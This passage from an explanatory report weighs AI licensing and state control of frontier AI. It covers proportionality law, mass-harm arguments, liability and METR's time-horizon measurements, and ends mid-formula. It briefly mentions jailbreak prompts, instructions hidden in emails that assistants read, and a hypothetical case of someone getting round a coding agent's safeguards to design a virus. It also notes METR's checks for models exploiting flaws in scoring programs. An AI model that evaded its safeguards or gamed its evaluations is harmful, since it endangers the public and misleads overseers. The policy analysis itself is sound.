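# Licensing or state control of advanced AI development: is it a proportionate safeguard?

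## What licensing and state control mean, and what makes a safeguard proportionate

Licensing of advanced AI means that a developer needs government permission before training or releasing certain models. State control is broader and covers any arrangement in which a government owns, runs or directs advanced AI development. Both proposals concern frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Supporters argue that if capabilities keep growing on trend, individuals or small groups will become able to cause mass harm, so governments should decide in advance who may build or release such models. Opponents answer that the forecasts are too weak to justify so heavy a restriction, or that concentrated control is the greater danger. The debate over whether such restrictions are proportionate to the danger was mostly about hypothetical rules until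 2026, when the United States government began to intervene in the release of particular models.

### The proposal of 2023

Licensing entered mainstream debate in the middle of 2023. On 16 May, Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, proposed to a US Senate subcommittee that an American or global agency license the most powerful AI systems, as PBS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee* (2023) reported. His written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023) was looser, recommending that the government consider "licensing or registration requirements for development and release" of models above a threshold of capability. That wording covers much of the range from light to heavy regulation, because registration only obliges a company to tell the government what it is doing, while licensing lets the government refuse permission.

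In July 2023, 24 researchers, some of them employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, made a fuller argument in *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023). They held that frontier models are too hard to predict, control and contain for industry self-regulation to suffice. They treated licensing as one of several means of enforcement and thought it made sense only for the highest-risk activities, where evidence points to possible large-scale harm and other approaches look inadequate. They thought it could be an excessive burden for the models of 2023. A summary by Anderljung, Schuett and Trager, also titled *Frontier AI Regulation*, still listed as an open question whether a licensing regime was "both warranted and feasible right now".

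Others were less hesitant. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approval regulation, lists supporters including Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, and Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, whose bipartisan framework would have made licences conditional on risk management, testing before release and incident reporting. Altman became less supportive, and by May 2025, according to Fortune (2025), he was asking the Senate for regulation that "does not slow us down". Because he has a stake in the outcome, his change of mind is weak evidence for or against licensing.

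### From disclosure to state monopoly

Licensing is one point on a range. The table runs roughly from the mildest safeguard to the strongest.

| Safeguard | What the government may do | What a developer may still do without permission |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Require information about models and safety practices | Train and release any model |
| Independent checks | Require an outside body to examine the model or the developer | Train any model, and release it after the check, whatever the findings |
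| Power to halt a release | Order a developer to hold back or withdraw a particular model | Train any model, and release it unless the government steps in |
| Licence to release | Refuse permission to put a model into wide use | Train any model and use it in-house |
| Licence to train | Refuse permission to start training above some threshold | Train models below the threshold |
| State direction of firms | Decide what private developers build, for whom and under what security | Own the company, with few free choices at the frontier |
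| State monopoly | Reserve the most advanced AI for one state-run or state-chartered project | Nothing at the frontier |

The milder proposals are worked out in more detail. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), written at the request of the state's governor, sets out a package of published safety information, legal protection for whistleblowers and outside evaluators, and a system for reporting harms after release. None of these measures lets an official stop a model, though regulators may respond to the information by using powers they already have. Under some proposals, the government accredits independent verifiers, which are bodies outside the developer, to examine the developer's models and safety practices.

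Anderljung and colleagues describe a regulator that can publicly name offenders, fine them and, in egregious cases, shut them out of the market. These penalties follow a breach, whereas a licensing regime prohibits an activity until the government approves it. *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (Brookings, 2024), by a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, calls a licence "an act of exclusion" and traces the device to the 1217 revision of Magna Carta, which required a licence to transfer crown lands. The commission oversees more than three million licences to use the radio spectrum, and its former chairman concluded from that experience that licences tend to end up protecting the businesses that hold them. He still calls for a dedicated federal AI regulator with enforceable standards for everyone, which shows that it is possible to support a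 strong regulator without supporting licensing.

The categories blur in practice. If developers wait for government approval that no law requires, they face de facto licensing, which can restrict a company as tightly as a statute but gives it no rules to appeal to. Among the stronger forms of control, ownership and the number of projects can vary independently. A centralised project is a single project that does all frontier training in a country or alliance, whoever owns it, so a private consortium could qualify. A government could also run its own laboratory alongside private competitors, which would be state control without a state monopoly.

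### A licence to train and a licence to release

The word "licensing" often covers different restrictions. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) divides model development into three stages, each of which could have its own licence: assembling the hardware, training the model and deploying it. Under this scheme, Microsoft would need a licence for the data centres where OpenAI trains its models, and OpenAI would need one licence to train a model there and another to offer it to customers.

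A licence to release resembles the regulation of medicines, which a company may develop but not sell until they have passed their tests. However, a model can do harm before anyone releases it. Someone may steal or leak it, or the developer may use it internally for months. The developer may also never intend to release it, and sell only what it produces. In Smith's example, a rival country steals a model trained on a poorly secured computing cluster, and a regulator who controls only releases has no chance to intervene.

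A licence to train closes that gap. Anderljung and colleagues suggest it could require security against theft, a register of safety incidents and a risk assessment before each new training run. Governments require permission to develop a product less often than permission to sell it, but there are precedents. Experimental aircraft in the United States need a special certificate to fly, and most people who hold certain dangerous pathogens must register with the government, undergo security assessments and submit to inspection.

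Licences to release a model and licences to train one require different evidence. A regulator deciding on a release can test the finished model, even if the tests are immature. Before a training run there is no model to test, so the regulator must rely on the developer's precautions and a forecast of what the run will produce. The usual stand-in for that forecast is a compute threshold, a legal trigger set by the number of operations used to train a model, such as 10^26. Anderljung and colleagues proposed a very large amount of compute as a first filter, while conceding that better data and algorithms can produce the same capability with less. A licence to train therefore depends more on prediction, and it also restricts more because it covers research and in-house use. Smith mentions a compromise in which only release needs a licence, but the developer must show at that point that training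 was safe and secure. This would not cover a company that never plans to release its model.

### The proportionality test

Courts have a settled test for deciding whether a restriction is too heavy for its purpose. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court stated in *Prohibition of professional partnership of lawyers with physicians and pharmacists is unconstitutional* that a law restricting fundamental rights must be suitable, necessary and appropriate to its purpose. A restriction is suitable if it works at least in part, and necessary if no milder measure would work equally well. It is appropriate if its benefits outweigh its burdens, a requirement many lawyers call balancing.

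In an early proportionality case, from 1886, the Prussian police ordered a landowner to remove a post from the edge of his property on grounds of public safety. *Proportionality Balancing and Global Constitutionalism* (Stone Sweet and Mathews, 2008) recounts that the Prussian Higher Administrative Court ruled against the police. The order was suitable, since removing the post would remove the danger, but it was unnecessary because a light on the post after dark would protect the public. If lighting would not have worked, a modern court would go on to weigh the danger to passers-by against the owner's loss.

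That final weighing can rule out measures that pass the first two steps. Grimm (2007), in *Proportionality in Canadian and German Constitutional Jurisprudence*, imagines a law that lets the police shoot a person dead when nothing else will stop the destruction of property. The law passes both steps because shooting protects the property and nothing milder would. It fails only when the person's life is weighed against the property.

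German jurists sketched the proportionality test in the late eighteenth century, and Prussian judges began to apply parts of it to the police in the 1880s. The Federal Constitutional Court first separated necessity from balancing in its *Apotheken-decision* (1958), which concerned a Bavarian law on pharmacies. The court also gave lawmakers more freedom to regulate how people practise an occupation than to regulate who may take it up. By analogy, a licence needs a stronger justification than a duty to disclose, because a licence governs whether a developer may do the work at all, while a duty to disclose governs only how the developer works.

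The test spread from Germany to the courts of Canada, South Africa, Israel and most of Europe, and into human rights law. In 1999 the UN Human Rights Committee's *General Comment No. 27*, on freedom of movement, required restrictions to be "the least intrusive instrument amongst those which might achieve the desired result". In some cases American courts similarly look for less restrictive means, but they have not adopted the full test, so for an American AI law proportionality is mainly a way to organise the argument. People can use it that way without believing that training a model is a fundamental right.

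The test does not settle who must prove the case when the facts are uncertain. Carl Gottlieb Svarez, one of the eighteenth-century jurists whom Stone Sweet and Mathews discuss, thought that freedom should prevail unless the state's interest clearly outweighed it. Canada's Supreme Court took a similar position in 1986, demanding "cogent and persuasive" evidence from the government. German judges have been more lenient. In the 1978 Kalkar case, on the risks of a new kind of nuclear plant, they lacked evidence about the technology and left the judgement to the legislature. But, as Grimm explains, they also required the legislature to monitor the technology and amend the law if necessary. The German court also holds that a state can breach the constitution by protecting people too little. Opponents of AI licensing tend to argue as Svarez did and supporters as the Kalkar judges did, and measuring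 AI capabilities will not settle their disagreement over the burden of proof.

Governments have adopted the word "proportionate" without the test that goes with it. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to consider "a pro-innovation and proportionate governance and regulatory approach". Under the declaration, such an approach maximises the benefits of AI and takes its risks into account, and it could include classifying risks to suit national circumstances and laws. This wording at most hints at weighing benefits against risks, and it does not mention whether a milder measure would be enough. A government could therefore cite it in support of either a disclosure rule or a state monopoly.

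### What a case for control must establish

Applying the test to licensing or state control yields a chain of five claims, and no single kind of evidence covers them all. Bommasani and colleagues argue that AI policy should draw on modelling, simulation, adversarial testing and historical cases rather than wait for observed harms, because the science of evaluating AI is too young to support the standards of proof common in medicine.

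1. Capabilities keep growing. The evidence here is trend extrapolation, which means extending a fitted line of past AI performance to predict future performance, together with the record of earlier predictions. One common yardstick is the time horizon, the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time.

2. These capabilities give people the means of mass harm. What counts is uplift: how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with the tools they already had. Controlled trials can measure it for parts of a dangerous task. Nobody can run a trial of the whole, so expert estimates have to fill the gap.

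3. Control would reduce the harm. This is suitability, and it depends on whether governments can detect forbidden training, prevent theft and cope with open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone with the hardware can run or change them. The former communications regulator writing for Brookings expected "pirate AI" on the pattern of pirate radio, recalling one illegal station that consisted of a laptop and a transmitter in a Brooklyn attic. Licensing and state monopoly in other technologies provide a record to compare.

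4. Milder measures would not do as well. This is necessity. Licensing is a form of non-proliferation, which reduces risk by limiting who can build or hold dangerous AI. Its rivals include disclosure and independent checks, and also resilience, the effort to make society harder to harm whoever holds the AI. Anderljung and colleagues give the example of companies that synthesise DNA screening their orders for dangerous sequences. The evidence has to be comparative, and there is little of it.

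5. The costs of control are smaller than the harm avoided. This is balancing. The costs include delayed benefits, protected incumbents and the danger of abuse by whoever holds the power to refuse. Political argument and the history of other technologies bear on this claim more than any benchmark does.

Doubt weakens some of these claims more than others. If growth in capability or its link to mass harm is uncertain, the expected harm falls, but a large enough catastrophe can make up for a low probability. A one per cent chance of a million deaths is still 10,000 expected deaths. However large the catastrophe, it cannot justify a safeguard that would not work, or one that a milder measure could replace at no loss. A safeguard that works only a little is harder to judge. Grimm notes that German judges accept even a slight contribution if no less intrusive measure would contribute as much, and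 the outcome then depends entirely on weighing the safeguard's benefits against its burdens.

The argument also has to justify the particular restriction proposed. Proof that untested releases are dangerous would support requiring a licence to release a model, but would not by itself support requiring a licence to train one. Advocates of a state monopoly would also have to show that licensing private firms could not provide the same protection.

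## The argument from mass harm to licensing or state monopoly

The case for licensing rests mostly on the number of people who could misuse an advanced AI model, while the case for a state monopoly depends more on the power of the few firms that build such models. Both start from the same forecast of rapid progress, so writers often treat them as one case, but an argument that justifies one policy may not justify the other.

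### Motive and ability

Dario Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, explains why individuals have so rarely caused mass destruction and why he expects AI to change that. Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and he published the essay in January 2026. His argument about misuse has four steps:

1. To cause mass destruction, a person or small group needs both the motive and the ability.
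2. Few people have both. Anyone able to make and release a plague is probably a trained molecular biologist with a promising career and a lot to lose.
3. AI could supply the ability to people who have only the motive, by walking them through the work.
4. Enough people have the motive that sooner or later one of them would act.

The second step rests mostly on how few exceptions there are. Amodei names the mathematician Theodore Kaczynski, who evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years, and Bruce Ivins, a biodefence researcher who seems to have carried out the anthrax attacks of 2001. He also names the cult Aum Shinrikyo, which killed 14 people with sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995. None of them used a contagious agent, and Amodei thinks making or obtaining one was beyond even them.

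Sceptics attacked the third step first, saying that a search engine offered the same information, and later that models helped with only parts of the task. Amodei replies that searching never supplied the practical know-how, and that by mid-2025 Anthropic's own measurements suggested that models might be doubling or tripling the chance of success in some areas.

The objection Amodei takes most seriously concerns the fourth step, and he says he has rarely seen it raised. People who could carry out an attack may still not attempt one. A pathogen may infect the person who releases it, is hard to aim at chosen victims, and does not fit the military fantasies of many violent people. The work could also take months, even with an AI model's guidance, and most disturbed individuals may lack the patience. Amodei answers that these barriers offer weak protection, because motives change, ideological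 terrorists such as the 9/11 hijackers prepare for a long time, and a rare motive needs to appear only once. He still thinks an attack is unlikely to come as soon as one becomes widely possible, but he fears the total risk across millions of people over several years.

Some invented figures illustrate how much the number of attacks depends on these other barriers. Suppose one person in a million would commit mass murder if it were easy. The expected number of such people is 0.03 among 30,000 people with the right skills, but 100 if AI extends those skills to 100 million people. If one in a hundred of those would persist for months and succeed, the expected number of catastrophes is one. If one in a hundred thousand would, it is 0.001. Nobody has a good estimate of that last fraction, so the argument establishes that AI could remove an important barrier, but not how many attacks would follow.

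Amodei's remedies are milder than his warnings might suggest, and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay more for the remedies. Amodei wants transparency laws first and stronger rules if the evidence grows, though he thinks the time for legislation aimed at bioweapons may be near. He argues for compulsion on economic grounds. Anthropic runs classifiers, separate programs that detect and block output related to bioweapons, and for some models they account for close to 5 per cent of the cost of answering users. A competitor can save that money by not running them. Only a rule that binds every developer removes this incentive, but the rule could simply require classifiers, without making developers get permission to release a model.

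Requiring a licence to release a model would add a check before the public gets access, which matters if the first failure could kill millions. The argument does not support a state monopoly, because it concerns how many people can use a dangerous model, not who built it. A state laboratory that offered unrestricted public access would create the same danger as a careless company.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

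In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a more general argument, in which AI plays only a small part. He starts from the lucky fact that an atomic bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Suppose instead that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Governments could close physics departments and confiscate batteries, but the secret would get out, and some people would use it.

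Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, no reliable mechanism solves global coordination problems, and people have a wide range of motives. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output lasting over a decade.

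The good intentions of most people offer no protection, because in a large enough population somebody will want to do almost anything. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to an "apocalyptic residual" whom no punishment would deter. He points out that both Aum Shinrikyo and Al-Qaeda sought nuclear and biological weapons. The more a weapon destroys, the harder it can be to make and still threaten civilisation. If a semi-skilled team of five needed a year to build one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive, but if the same team could make a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, civilisation would probably fall within a few years.

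He suggests that halving the number of people with apocalyptic motives would cut the risk from easy weapons by only 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows whether a new technology would let one attacker kill a million people or a billion, so the number of attackers needed to devastate civilisation could lie anywhere within a range of several orders of magnitude. Halving the pool of attackers shrinks it by only 0.3 orders of magnitude, which is 10 per cent of a range of three orders and 5 per cent of a range of six. The same arithmetic applies to halving the number of people with access to the weapon. A licensing scheme that many people could evade would therefore do little against this kind of threat, while one that cut access a thousandfold could do a great deal.

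Bostrom acknowledges that whether any such technology awaits discovery is an open question, but says it would be unreasonable to feel confident that none does. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubts that the world is becoming more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too heavily on governance. Applying the hypothesis to AI also requires the premise that a widely available model would make some weapon easy enough to matter.

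If that premise holds, licensing looks like a partial remedy. Bostrom thinks a general halt to technology is hopeless and argues that only very intensive policing and strong global governance would protect against the whole range of possible dangers. He suggests narrower steps against particular dangers, such as licensing amateur biology and having a few closely monitored companies synthesise DNA as a service, so that nobody can buy a synthesis machine. The closest equivalent in AI would be to let people use the most capable models through monitored providers and to require a licence before anyone publishes the parameters. A national monopoly would protect no better against domestic attackers, and neither measure would bind other countries.

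Critics of this reasoning object that if the size of a catastrophe can make up for its low probability, a large enough one can justify almost any restriction. Bostrom himself describes a system in which everyone wears a necklace of cameras and microphones, and calculates that at about $140 per person per year it would cost less than 1 per cent of world output. But control also carries a small chance of disaster. Bostrom notes that if a pernicious ideology captured a world government, political progress might end for good. Once both kinds of disaster are counted, multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses no longer favours control, and the choice depends on evidence that one danger is more likely than the other.

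Bostrom accepts much of this. He thinks the strength of his argument is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true, and he offers no overall verdict on surveillance or world government. His best reply is that a dangerous discovery might leave only days or hours to respond, while the institutions needed to contain it take years to build. That is a reason to create some powers before the evidence is in, and perhaps to leave them unused, although he concedes that an unused system of control can also fall into the wrong hands. Amodei sets a stricter limit. He rejects the attitude that no action is too extreme when humanity's fate is at stake, partly because he expects it to provoke a backlash.

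### Why regulate the developer

Governments could accept the argument so far and still prefer to pursue criminals and leave developers alone. Anderljung and colleagues give three reasons why that would not be enough.

The first is that developers do not know what their models can do. Overall performance improves smoothly as developers add computing power and data, but some skills, such as modular arithmetic or answering questions in Farsi, have seemed to appear suddenly. Researchers dispute how real these jumps are. Capabilities also grow after release, and nobody can test for every possible use in advance. Users find better ways to prompt a model, connect it to search engines and other tools, or train it further on specialised data.

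Their second reason is that developers cannot reliably stop misuse once a model is widely used. People find prompts that get round a model's training, and attackers can hide instructions in an email that an AI assistant will read. Developers often cannot tell from a request whether its purpose is harmful, since the same copywriting skill can be used for a company newsletter or a propaganda campaign.

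Finally, models can spread beyond their developers. Training a leading model in 2023 cost tens of millions of dollars, but running one cost far less, so many more people could misuse a model than could build it. Meta announced its LLaMA model in February 2023 and gave access to researchers who applied, and within a week users had posted the parameters on several websites. Rivals can also reproduce a result independently, as academics did within about two years for AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures.

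The problems are worse in combination. A developer may release a model without knowing that it is dangerous, find that the safeguards fail, and be unable to recall the copies. This is a good argument for acting before release, and the danger of theft is a reason to act during training too. The argument is strongest for open-weight models, because a company that keeps its model on its own servers can still add safeguards or withdraw it.

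But the uncertainty about capabilities also weakens the case for licensing. If the developer's tests miss a dangerous capability, a licensing authority that relies on similar tests will probably miss it too and grant the licence. Wide use is one of the main ways developers learn what a model can do. Banning all release until a model is proved safe would cut off much of that evidence, while requiring release in stages, starting with small groups, would preserve it. And if rivals can match a model within a year or two, refusing one company a licence only delays the risk, unless the same rule binds every developer able to catch up.

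Anderljung and colleagues also see risks in acting early. Rules written before anyone understands the technology may lock in the wrong tests or burden research that would make models safer. A regulator with too little expertise may come to depend on the companies it oversees, and even a competent one can strengthen the firms already in the market. They want governments to develop standards and hire experts first. None of the three problems they identify requires a single developer, and a state project would face the first two as a company does.

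### Harm that no company could pay for

An opponent of licensing can propose that developers release what they like and pay damages if things go wrong, because a company that must pay for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent it. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, the legal economist Steven Shavell (1984) identified four considerations for choosing between liability after harm occurs and safety regulation beforehand: whether the authorities or the private parties know more about the risk, whether the responsible party could pay for the full harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and how much each system costs to run.

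A company's ability to pay damages matters most for catastrophes. Let x be a company's spending on precautions, p(x) the resulting probability of disaster, and h the harm. Society does best when the company chooses x to minimise x + p(x)h. A company whose assets y are smaller than h can lose only y, so it minimises x + p(x)y and spends too little. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion could spend $100 million to reduce the chance of a trillion-dollar catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point. This would prevent $1 billion in expected harm but save the developer only $50 million in expected damages, so the developer would not spend the money.

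The chance of escaping a lawsuit supports the same conclusion. After a biological attack, victims would have to find out which model the attacker had used and prove that it made a difference, and someone else might have altered the model since its release. Administrative cost is a less clear consideration. Liability costs little until someone suffers harm, which is an advantage when disasters are rare, but regulation may also cost little because there are few frontier developers to supervise.

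Developers usually understand their own models better than officials do, which seems to favour liability over regulation. This advantage shrinks if the developer is also unaware of the model's dangerous capabilities, and disclosure rules can reduce it further. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) finds, in a formal model, that neither liability nor regulation alone reduces risk as much as it should, and that using them together is generally better.

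Shavell's analysis is a strong objection to relying on lawsuits alone, but it falls well short of showing that developers need a licence. What he calls regulation includes ordinary safety standards. A government could also require insurance, or charge each developer a tax equal to the expected harm, which a company can often afford even when it could never pay for the harm itself. For a one per cent chance of a trillion-dollar loss, the tax would be $10 billion. But insurers or tax officials would have to estimate that probability, and they would know no more about it than a licensing authority.

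A licence has one clear advantage over penalties for breaking a safety rule. Inspectors can punish a breach they find in time, but if the first serious breach causes a catastrophe, the company won't be able to pay the fine or the damages. This supports requiring permission where a single mistake could be ruinous, but not state ownership, since governments are often harder to sue than companies.

### Weapon or general-purpose technology

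In early March 2026, the economics blogger Noah Smith compared AI with weapons in the Noahpinion post *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* He argues that chatbots can only advise, but AI agents can carry out tasks by themselves. He imagines an angry teenager who gets round the safeguards on a coding agent, has it design a lethal virus with a long incubation period, and tells it to find a laboratory that will make the virus and post him a sample. American law lets citizens own guns but not tanks with working main guns. Smith expects AI agents to become more dangerous than either, and notes that anyone can use them without a licence.

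Opponents of licensing, among them the venture capital firm a16z and the policy analyst Adam Thierer, reply that AI is a general-purpose technology, not a weapon. Noah Smith partly agrees. He notes that a driver can commit mass murder with a car, yet governments let the public drive because treating cars like guns would wreck the economy. Keeping AI agents from ordinary people, he argues, would likewise sacrifice large productivity gains. But he suspects the real reason agents are unregulated is that nobody has yet used one for a terrible attack.

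A technology with many good uses can still be dangerous, and governments already license things with peaceful uses, including dangerous pathogens and aircraft. Banning a general-purpose model does more damage, though, because it also blocks the harmless uses, which are nearly all of them. The dispute therefore depends partly on whether developers can separate the dangerous uses from the rest. Where a classifier can block help with pathogens at a cost of a few per cent, there is little reason to withhold the whole model. But anyone who runs an open-weight model can leave the classifier out, so the comparison with weapons is stronger for those models.

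Even where the analogy holds, it does not by itself justify licensing developers. Gun laws mostly regulate who may own a gun. Governments license drivers and set safety standards for cars, but carmakers do not need permission to start designing a new model. By analogy, a government might check the identity of people who want an agent without safeguards, or restrict what agents may order from laboratories.

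### The monopoly on force

Noah Smith's other argument is the one that could lead to a state monopoly. He argues that a state can make laws and protect its citizens only if no private force can defeat it. Many people in the AI industry expect frontier AI to become at least as powerful as nuclear weapons, which no state lets a private company own. If one company controlled a superintelligent AI, its chief executive would in effect rule the world, and if several companies did, their chief executives would rule as warlords. He concludes that governments will try to take control of frontier AI in some way once it is likely to become a weapon of mass destruction, and that companies should submit.

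Ben Thompson had made a similar argument a few days earlier in *Anthropic and Alignment*, published in his technology newsletter Stratechery. He was responding to Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Thompson says current models are clearly not powerful enough to rival the US military. If they are on course to be, he thinks the government will not tolerate an independent centre of power, and Anthropic must either leave decisions about use to Congress and the president or be destroyed or have its chief executive removed.

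Much of Thompson's argument is a prediction about how states behave. He calls it "basic and brutal" and says it does not depend on any belief in American democracy. But even if a government would crush a rival, it might not be right to do so, and the public might not be safer afterwards. Thompson quotes and endorses a possible justification from Palmer Luckey, founder of the arms company Anduril, who argues that in a democracy elected leaders, not company executives, should decide how the military acts.

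Luckey's principle covers the use of AI, not its development. Private companies build fighter aircraft and missiles, and governments decide where to send them. Thompson's first option would likewise let Anthropic keep building models. He says the state has an interest in what such a company may do at all, beyond the terms it offers the military. But he also argues that the best defence against AI will be more AI, and that open-source models are ultimately safer than a few closed ones. That view counts against a state monopoly and most licensing.

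The policy writer Dean Ball, whom Noahpinion quotes at length, agrees that the military should probably not accept a contractor's limits on policy, but thinks it should have cancelled the contract and explained why rather than threatening to ruin the company. He argues that the threat shows every investor that private property lasts only as long as the government finds it convenient. Noah Smith replies that the state's monopoly on force comes before property rights. That reply is persuasive if a company could defeat the army, but much less so while it is only a supplier with unwelcome terms.

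The argument therefore justifies a state monopoly only if merely possessing frontier AI would let a company defy the state, whatever the law said about its use. Neither writer proves this. If it became true, licensing would offer little protection, because a company able to defeat the army could also ignore its regulator. The government would have to take control before then, based on a forecast. But an AI system with that much power would give whoever ran the state's project the same advantage over courts, voters and other countries. Amodei worries about this more than about lone attackers, and expects the threat to come mainly from larger and more established actors, including governments.

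## How trends in AI capability are measured and extended

Fears of lone attackers and of overly powerful companies both depend on what AI models will be able to do in a few years. Forecasters usually estimate this by extrapolating trends, which requires a common scale for comparing past models. The most common scale in policy debate is the time horizon, which the non-profit evaluator METR introduced in 2025. The main alternative is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), published by the research group Epoch AI, which combines the results of many tests.

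### From tasks to a time horizon

Ordinary benchmark scores are hard to translate into what a model could do in practice. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) proposed the time horizon as a way to express a model's ability in human terms.

The procedure starts with a set of tasks, which numbered 228 by January 2026. They are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and take people anywhere from a second to more than 20 hours. Each comes with written instructions and a program that marks the result as a success or a failure. METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to do the tasks as fast as they can. People usually make about four attempts at each task, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026). METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which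 gives one very slow attempt less influence than an ordinary average would. For 29 per cent of the tasks, it has no usable measurements and relies on an expert's estimate.

Next, the model attempts each task, typically six times, working alone with a set of software tools. METR checks the runs for cheating, such as exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. It then fits a logistic curve to the successes and failures:

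log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a human t minutes. A more able model has a higher α, and β sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. METR estimates both numbers separately for each model and gives less weight to tasks from large families of similar tasks.

The 50% time horizon is the task length at which p is one half. There the left side of the equation is zero, so log₂ t = α/β, and the horizon is

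h = 2^(α/β)

If α is 5.6 and β is 0.7, then α/β is 8 and the 50% horizon is 2⁸, or 256 minutes, a little over four hours. For an 80% horizon, the left side of the equation is log 4, about 1.39, and the same model's horizon falls by about three-quarters, to about 65 minutes.

The last step is a straight-line regression of the logarithm of the horizon on release date, across frontier models:

log₂ h = a + bD

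When the release date D is measured in years, b is the number of doublings per year and 1/b is the doubling time. A slope of 3.33 doublings a year gives a doubling time of 0.3 years, or 3.6 months. The earlier steps do not use release dates, so the steady growth is a finding rather than an assumption of the method.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take humans, though people often misread it as how long an AI agent works. Agents usually finish much faster than humans when they succeed at all. Success also varies among tasks of similar length, so an agent with a two-hour horizon does not have an even chance at every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, whose horizon was then a little over two hours, always succeeded at about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed at another third and had mixed results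 on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project. A programmer who already knew the code might need much less time, so METR suggests comparing the model with a new hire or a freelance contractor.

### What the error bars cover

METR calculates its error bars by repeatedly drawing random samples from its task families, tasks and runs, refitting the curve each time and recording how much the horizon changes. The interval shows how much the estimate might change if METR had written a different set of similar tasks. It is often a factor of two in either direction. It is wider for the strongest models because few tasks are hard enough to show where they begin to fail. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 of about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

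These intervals do not cover some kinds of error, including error from the choice of curve. A logistic fit is sensitive to how a model does on very easy tasks, where a few odd failures can flatten the whole curve. In a March research note, METR (2026) found that reasonable alternative curves would lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35 per cent and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100 per cent.

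The human task times are another source of uncertainty. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite in January, 31 tasks would take a human eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them. Resampling cannot reveal errors in the other 26 times, because every sample draws on the same estimates. If all human times were too high by the same proportion, the time horizons would be too long but the doubling time would be right. If experts overestimated long tasks in particular, the newest models' horizons would be overstated most, and growth would look faster than it is.

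The intervals also do not account for how these tasks differ from other kinds of work. That difference matters more than any of this to a regulator worried about pathogens.

### Current readings

METR's estimates of the doubling time depend on the starting year and on the set of tasks.

| Task suite | Models released | Doubling time | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 170 tasks (2025) | 2019 onwards | 196 days | 162 to 223 days |
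| 170 tasks (2025) | 2023 onwards | 165 days | 129 to 211 days |
| 170 tasks (2025) | 2024 onwards | 109 days | none given |
| 228 tasks (January 2026) | 2023 onwards | 131 days | 107 to 161 days |
| 228 tasks (January 2026) | 2024 onwards | 89 days | none given |

The "seven months" cited in many policy papers comes from the 196-day figure. Part of the later acceleration came from the change of tasks. On the new suite, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent, which steepened the trend even though the models had not changed. But the old suite also shows faster growth from 2024, so the new tasks cannot explain all of the acceleration.

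By the spring of 2026, models were becoming too capable for the test, and METR began to warn that readings above 16 hours were unreliable. It added longer tasks and published new results in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours for public models, or more than three eight-hour working days. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour.

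The 27 hours apply to tasks with checkable answers. The November update also included work that calls for judgement, and models did worse on it. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

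The leading companies have more capable models than those they have released to the public. METR has had some access to unreleased models at Anthropic. METR's main estimate, which the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is that capabilities there have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the acceleration. Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help rival developers.

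### The Epoch Capabilities Index

METR's estimate for Anthropic uses the second scale, the ECI, which needs no human timings and isn't tied to software. Developers test models on dozens of benchmarks, but no model has taken them all, and the older tests are too easy for new models. The ECI addresses this with a method from Ho and colleagues (2025), *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, for putting all these scores on one scale.

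The idea comes from item response theory, a branch of statistics that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model m gets an ability C and each benchmark b gets a difficulty D. Each benchmark also gets a slope α, which describes how sharply scores rise as ability increases. The expected score is

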